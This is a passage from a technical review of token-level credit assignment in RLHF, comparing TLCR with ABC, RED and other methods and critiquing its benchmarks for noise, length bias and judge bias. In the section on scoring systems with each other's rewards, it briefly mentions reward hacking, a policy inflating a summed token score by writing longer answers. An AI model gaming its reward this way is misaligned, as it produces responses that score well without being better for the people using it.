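Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divide the score using the reward model's attention weights, which control how strongly the network draws on each token when it computes the score. Their method, attention-based credit (ABC), takes the weights from the last layer, averages them over its parallel attention heads and rescales them to add up to 1 over the response. With $\alpha_t$ for the weight of token $t$ and $T$ for the last position, the rewards are

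$$r_t = \begin{cases} \beta\,\alpha_t R_\phi(x,y) & \text{for } t < T \\ \beta\,\alpha_T R_\phi(x,y) + (1-\beta)R_\phi(x,y) & \text{for } t = T. \end{cases}$$

Here $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the score ABC spreads out. The rewards add up to $R_\phi(x,y)$ for any $\beta$. The method needs almost no extra computation, because the reward model calculates the attention weights anyway.

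Attention weights are never negative, however, so ABC can't give a token a reward of the opposite sign to the score. If the answer naming Elon Musk scores -2, ABC may give "Elon" the largest penalty, but it can't reward "Chief". Yoon and colleagues criticise ABC for failing to separate positive from negative contributions. *SCAR* (2025) argues that attention is only a rough proxy for importance. It instead uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and credit each piece of text with its average marginal contribution to the score.

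Another problem is that ABC's rewards for early tokens depend on the complete response. A mistake at the end lowers the score, which reduces the rewards of all the earlier tokens. But PPO's return for the mistaken token includes only rewards from that token on, so it omits most of the reduction. Chan and colleagues prove that ABC doesn't change which policy is optimal, but this doesn't guarantee that PPO's updates move towards that policy.

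*RED* avoids this problem by giving each token the change in the reward model's score when that token joins the text:

$$r_t = R_\phi(x, y_{\le t}) - R_\phi(x, y_{<t}).$$

If the score is 0.5 before "Elon" and -1.8 after it, "Elon" gets a reward of -2.3, and the rewards for earlier words stay the same. Adding up the rewards cancels the intermediate scores and leaves $R_\phi(x,y) - R_\phi(x)$, the score of the full response minus the score of the prompt alone. The total is therefore not exactly the original score, although the paper's introduction says it is. The difference is harmless because the prompt's score is the same for every response to it.

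The formula has the same form as the one-step advantage, with the reward model's scores for unfinished text in place of value estimates. But Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model trained only on complete responses can give arbitrary scores to partial ones and still minimise its loss. For example, it could score all unfinished text at 0, which would reduce RED's token rewards to a single reward at the end.

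Rashid and colleagues studied methods that use partial scores to choose each next token without training the policy, so a bad score leads directly to a bad choice. In RED, errors in the partial scores cancel out in the total, so they make credit assignment noisier but don't change the objective. The theorem also describes what can happen rather than what usually happens. On question answering, *RED* reports better results than ordinary PPO with three base models, while ABC did worse than PPO. The same objection doesn't apply to TLCR, because its discriminator is trained with a target for every token.

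Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *S2T-RLHF* that dividing a score very finely can amplify noise and make training unstable when preferences are noisy and apply only to whole responses. To divide the score among sentences, their method replaces each sentence with alternatives, measures how the score changes, and sets the shares with a formula from bargaining theory. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens. The shares add up to the original score, though in practice the method applies them as limited adjustments to PPO's advantages.

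The results support only part of the argument. Under aggressive training settings, allocation by token alone was less stable early on than allocation by sentence, but by the end of ordinary training it had reached a higher reward. When GPT-4o-mini compared the responses, the full method beat the sentence-only version in 54.5% of comparisons and lost in 35.4%. It lost to the token-only version more often, in 41.6%. Token-level credit therefore seems worth having, despite some risk early in training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues didn't test TLCR, which they describe as requiring an additional model. Their argument about noise also applies less directly to TLCR, because its rewards come from token-level labels rather than from a divided score.

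Two papers from 2026 use the reward model's gradients, which indicate how its score would respond to small changes in each token. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan and colleagues) uses them to estimate the effect of replacing each token with a blank one. Each token receives the full reward for its reasoning step, plus a share of that reward based on the token's estimated effect, so the token rewards don't add up to the step reward. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues) instead redistributes GRPO's advantage for a response among its tokens, keeping its sign and average.

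TLCR doesn't use a sequence-level score, so its objective differs from that of ordinary RLHF. Suppose a 60-token answer contains a two-token false name with rewards of -1 each, while its other 58 tokens earn 0.1 each, for a total of 3.8. A correct answer of ten tokens at 0.3 each earns only 3. TLCR would favour the longer answer, even if people would reject it because of the false name. A reward model trained on whole responses could learn to penalise the false name enough to outweigh the rest of the answer, and dividing its score among the tokens would preserve that judgment. It would also preserve the reward model's mistakes, such as favouring longer answers when people don't. TLCR doesn't inherit those mistakes, but its training never checks whether the sum of its token rewards agrees with people's choices between complete responses.

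## Results against sequence-level and discrete token-level rewards

TLCR beat every baseline that Yoon and colleagues tested, including the same method with rounded rewards. The reason is less clear, because most baselines differ from TLCR in more than one way.

### Models and baselines

Every system started from Llama-2-7B and used the full-hh-rlhf dataset. Yoon and colleagues randomly split its 112,000 training examples, using 20% for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 40% for each of the two later stages. They ran each experiment three times with different random seeds and reported the averages.

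Two of the baselines, PPO-seq and ReMax, use reinforcement learning with a sequence-level reward. ReMax is a simpler algorithm than PPO and has no value network. DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs, although the TLCR paper mistakenly says that it uses no preference data. FIGA fine-tunes the model with fixed weights on edited tokens.

The last two systems are controls. PPO-synthetic is ordinary PPO with a reward model trained on pairs of rejected responses and GPT-4's revisions of them, so it shows the effect of the edited data without token-level rewards. TLCR-fixed is TLCR with its rewards rounded to +1, 0 or -1.

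### Benchmark and human results

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 picks the better of two systems' responses to each of 805 instructions. The last column shows how often GPT-4 picked TLCR's response over the other system's.

| System | MT-Bench, first turn | MT-Bench, second turn | MT-Bench, overall | TLCR's win rate on AlpacaEval |
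|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 4.78 | 3.01 | 3.90 | 84.89% |
| PPO-synthetic | 4.90 | 3.53 | 4.21 | not reported |
| DPO | 5.10 | 3.56 | 4.33 | 80.12% |
| FIGA | 5.11 | 3.57 | 4.35 | 77.31% |
| PPO-seq | 5.29 | 4.08 | 4.68 | 77.19% |
| ReMax | 5.66 | 3.86 | 4.76 | 66.65% |
| TLCR-fixed | 5.47 | 4.30 | 4.89 | 60.76% |
| TLCR | 5.71 | 4.38 | 5.04 | |

ReMax is the stronger sequence-level baseline on both benchmarks, although Yoon and colleagues emphasise TLCR's gain of 0.36 over PPO-seq. ReMax almost matches TLCR on the first turn of MT-Bench, and nearly all of TLCR's lead comes from the follow-up questions.

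In the human test, five annotators compared answers to 100 prompts from the dataset's test set and chose their favorite among those from SFT, PPO-seq, TLCR-fixed and TLCR. TLCR received 45.23% of the votes, whereas four equally good systems would get about 25% each. This is the only one of the three tests that doesn't rely on GPT-4's judgment, but it doesn't show how often people would prefer TLCR to TLCR-fixed if they saw only those two.

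### Edited data, token-level rewards and continuous values

With the two controls, TLCR's gain of 0.36 over PPO-seq on MT-Bench splits into three steps:

| Change | Effect on MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| Replace the original preferences with GPT-4's edits (PPO-seq to PPO-synthetic) | -0.47 |
| Replace the sequence-level reward with discrete token-level rewards (PPO-synthetic to TLCR-fixed) | +0.68 |
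| Make the token-level rewards continuous (TLCR-fixed to TLCR) | +0.15 |

GPT-4's edits made ordinary PPO worse and helped only when the rewards marked which tokens GPT-4 had changed. This is the paper's best evidence that token-level rewards matter, because PPO-synthetic and TLCR-fixed learned from the same text.

But the 0.68 improvement is over an unusually weak baseline, PPO-synthetic. PPO-seq is better and needs no GPT-4 edits, so someone choosing between methods would not train PPO-synthetic. Discrete token-level rewards improve on PPO-seq by only 0.21. Better credit assignment may also not account for all of the 0.68, because TLCR-fixed sums its rewards over the response and so may encourage a different length.

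Yoon and colleagues don't explain why the edited data hurt ordinary PPO, but it may be because each rejected response is too similar to its revision. The original pairs train a reward model to compare very different answers, while the edited pairs train it to detect small changes in wording, some of which may only reflect GPT-4's habits. PPO then uses this reward model to score whole, unedited responses.

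The comparison with FIGA, the paper's example of fixed token-level rewards from earlier work, is a poor test of continuous rewards because FIGA trains on stored responses instead of the policy's own. The gap of 0.69 between FIGA and TLCR therefore combines the effect of reinforcement learning with that of the reward values. FIGA also beat PPO in Guo and colleagues' tests but lost to PPO-seq by 0.33 in the TLCR paper's. The models and data were different, but baselines also often do less well in other people's papers.

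TLCR-fixed is a much cleaner comparison because it shares TLCR's discriminator and training algorithm, but some of the 0.15 difference could come from the larger average size of its rounded rewards. Scaling those rewards down to TLCR's average size would show how much.

### Scoring each system on the others' rewards

Yoon and colleagues also scored the trained policies with all three kinds of reward. On the sequence-level reward, PPO-seq scored 4.28, TLCR 4.13 and TLCR-fixed 3.04. PPO-seq scored well below TLCR on the token-level rewards, with 25.7 on the discrete reward and 17.0 on the continuous one. Yoon and colleagues conclude that sequence-level feedback has limited ability to improve text at the token level.

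That conclusion doesn't follow, because TLCR was trained on the token-level rewards and PPO-seq wasn't. A policy trained to maximise a score should do well on it whether or not its responses are better, as happens in reward hacking. The token-level scores also seem to be totals over tokens, since a single token can earn at most 1. If so, a policy can raise its score just by writing more.

TLCR's 4.13 on the sequence-level reward is more informative, because TLCR never trained on this reward and still came within 0.15 of PPO-seq, which did. TLCR-fixed scored more than a point below PPO-seq, so continuous rewards seem to agree better than discrete ones with preferences between whole responses. But the sequence-level reward isn't an independent standard of quality either, since TLCR-fixed did better than PPO-seq on MT-Bench despite its much lower score on this reward.

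### A similar experiment with a different result

*Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar idea and found nearly the opposite pattern. It used AlpacaFarm, a set of data and tools for comparing methods that learn from preferences. Claude-2 made small improvements to the less preferred response in each pair, and a reward model learned to score the edited version above the original.

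This reward model gives each token a reward $r_t$ and scores a response by the average:

$$R(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

It has no token labels. Instead, it fits the Bradley-Terry model to the difference between the two averages. Suppose that the edited response $\tilde{y}$ and the original $\hat{y}$ both have $T$ tokens, and that every unchanged token gets the same reward in both. The unchanged tokens then cancel out:

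$$R(\tilde{y}) - R(\hat{y}) = \frac{1}{T}\left(\sum_{\text{changed}} \tilde{r}_t - \sum_{\text{changed}} \hat{r}_t\right).$$

The model can only fit the preference by raising the rewards of Claude-2's new tokens or lowering those of the tokens they replaced. In practice, the rewards of the unchanged tokens cancel only approximately, because edits often change the response's length and the tokens after an edit have a different context. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that this way of allocating rewards works.

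They trained LLaMA-7B with PPO and had Claude compare its responses with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model:

| Training data for the reward model | Reward | Win rate against Davinci003 |
|---|---|---|
| Original preferences | sequence-level | 46.5% ± 1.8 |
| Edited responses | sequence-level | 51.2% ± 1.8 |
| Edited responses | token-level | 51.6% ± 1.8 |

Here the edited data produced almost all of the improvement, 4.7 points, and token-level rewards added 0.4. If the ±1.8 is a standard error, the difference between two rows has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The 0.4-point gain would then be indistinguishable from zero, and even the 4.7-point gain would be slightly less than two standard errors.

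The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement:

| | TLCR | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Editor | GPT-4, with the chosen response | Claude-2, without the chosen response |
| Source of token rewards | classifier trained on token labels | scores fitted to pairs of responses |
| Judge | GPT-4 | Claude |
| Policy | Llama-2-7B | LLaMA-7B |
| Data | full-hh-rlhf | AlpacaFarm |
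| PPO on original preferences | trained for the comparison | result from the 2023 AlpacaFarm paper |

The last row could matter a lot, because Xu and colleagues didn't train the 46.5% baseline themselves. Some of the apparent benefit of edited data could therefore come from other differences between the two training runs. The editing also differed. In Xu and colleagues' examples, Claude-2 sometimes adds whole sentences to an answer, even though the prompt asks for minimal changes. A sequence-level reward model can easily learn from such edits that fuller answers are better. It may be less likely to learn this from GPT-4's edits.

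Both experiments are consistent with token-level rewards helping most when a sequence-level reward model can't make good use of the edits. The sequence-level model couldn't do so in TLCR's experiment, which left a lot of room for improvement, but it already did well in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

Token-level rewards may also make training faster without making the final policy much better. Xu and colleagues report that PPO reached its best performance in two hours with token-level rewards and edited data, compared with four hours for standard RLHF. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect little difference in the final policy. It argues that a reward for the whole response is enough to estimate the policy gradient (the direction in which to change the policy) without bias, even when the token-level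 rewards are unknown. An unbiased estimate can still be noisy, so token-level rewards could save training time even if both kinds of reward produce similar final policies.

Yoon and colleagues trained for only one pass over the data. If PPO-seq was still improving at that point, longer training could have reduced TLCR's lead.

### How precise the benchmarks are

The paper gives no error bars, although three runs per system would have allowed a rough estimate. The differences on MT-Bench are small for a benchmark with only 80 questions. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 language-model judgments to find the smallest difference between two systems that a benchmark can reliably detect. For MT-Bench with one judge, this was 0.54 points on a 0-to-5 scale, or about 1 point on MT-Bench's own scale.

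By that standard, only TLCR's lead of 1.14 over SFT is large enough. Its leads over PPO-seq (0.36) and TLCR-fixed (0.15) are far too small, as were all 17 published MT-Bench improvements that Anand checked. The threshold is probably somewhat strict for TLCR, because it allows for disagreement among nine judges, one of them deliberately weak. It also comes from a generic grading scheme, though MT-Bench's own scheme gave a similar figure.

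AlpacaEval provides stronger evidence. It compares responses in pairs, and Anand found that judges agree much better when they choose between two responses than when they grade each one separately. With 805 instructions, the standard error of a win rate between two equal systems is about 1.8 points, so TLCR's 60.76% win rate against TLCR-fixed is very unlikely to be due to the choice of instructions. The averages don't show how much results vary between training runs.

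MT-Bench is also no longer very useful for comparing strong models. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), ten newer models averaged 9.58 out of 10 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge. Average scores differed by about two points depending on the judge, so the 9.58 is not directly comparable with TLCR's 5.04, which GPT-4 assigned.

### Length and the choice of judge

A precise benchmark can still measure the wrong thing, such as how detailed an answer is. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked a version of GPT-4 Turbo to be as concise or as detailed as possible, and compared the answers with its standard ones. The concise answers had a win rate of 22.9%, and the detailed answers 64.3%. Asking for more detail was enough to produce a higher win rate than TLCR's 60.76% over TLCR-fixed.

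To correct for this, Dubois and colleagues fit a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length. They then set the length difference to zero and recompute the win rate. The range for GPT-4 Turbo shrinks to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and the benchmark's ranking of models agrees better with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous models' responses. (The rank correlation rises from 0.94 to 0.98.)

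Yoon and colleagues used the original version without this correction. They also don't report the average length of the trained systems' responses, which is a serious gap for a method that adds up rewards over tokens. They show full responses to only one prompt, a question about cool music from the 1920s. TLCR's answer is about 160 words long and PPO-seq's is 55, but FIGA's is as long as TLCR's, so length alone can't explain TLCR's high win rates.

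The example also shows that length is hard to separate from quality. PPO-seq attributes "The Charleston" to Scott Joplin, who died years before it was written, and TLCR-fixed attributes it to Glenn Miller. TLCR avoids such mistakes by listing genres and performers instead of songs, but it wrongly dates the origin of the blues to the 1920s. A judge could reasonably prefer TLCR's longer answer for its information or mark it down for not quite answering the question.

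*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2025) attributes win rates partly to qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, and partly to the amount of information, which does. It proposes comparing each response with a reference response of similar length. The human test doesn't rule out length bias in TLCR's results, because people can favour longer answers too. Dubois and colleagues explain that AlpacaEval's developers originally left length uncorrected for this reason.

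GPT-4 also does both the editing and the judging. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that language models used as judges favour models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. TLCR's policy doesn't imitate GPT-4's text directly, but its rewards favour the words GPT-4 adds.

PPO-synthetic is a partial check on this. Its reward model was trained on the same GPT-4 edits, but it scored below PPO-seq with GPT-4 as the judge. So training on GPT-4's edits isn't enough to raise a system's score when GPT-4 is the judge. Token-level rewards could still transfer GPT-4's tendencies more effectively than a sequence-level reward does, and using a judge from another company would be a simple test of that. The same problem arises with Claude in Xu and colleagues' experiment, where it would favour both systems that used edited data.

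### Later comparisons

As of December 2026, there seems to be no independent replication of TLCR and no later paper that clearly uses it as a baseline. Its results therefore still come from one group, one dataset and one model size. Yoon and colleagues list the single dataset and the 7-billion-parameter model as limitations.

Later papers cite the method or discuss the general approach. *Token-Level Credit Assignment Optimization for Generative Document Retrieval* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions continuous token-level rewards as earlier work but computes its own rewards differently. Its model finds a document by generating the document's identifier token by token. Each token's reward depends on how closely the model's internal state matches its state when generating the correct identifier.

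Researchers who compare token-level methods tend to choose ones that need no edits. Zhou and colleagues' strongest token-level baseline was RTO, which runs PPO on token rewards derived from a DPO model and performed about as well as DPO or better. For mathematical reasoning, Wu and colleagues chose PRIME and SPRO. PRIME keeps training its reward model alongside the policy, using only the correctness of final answers. SPRO derives rewards from how far the policy's token probabilities have moved from those of a reference model.

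Yoon and colleagues published TLCR's code and ran their experiments on eight A100 GPUs, so a replication with length-controlled win rates and a different judge would be fairly cheap.
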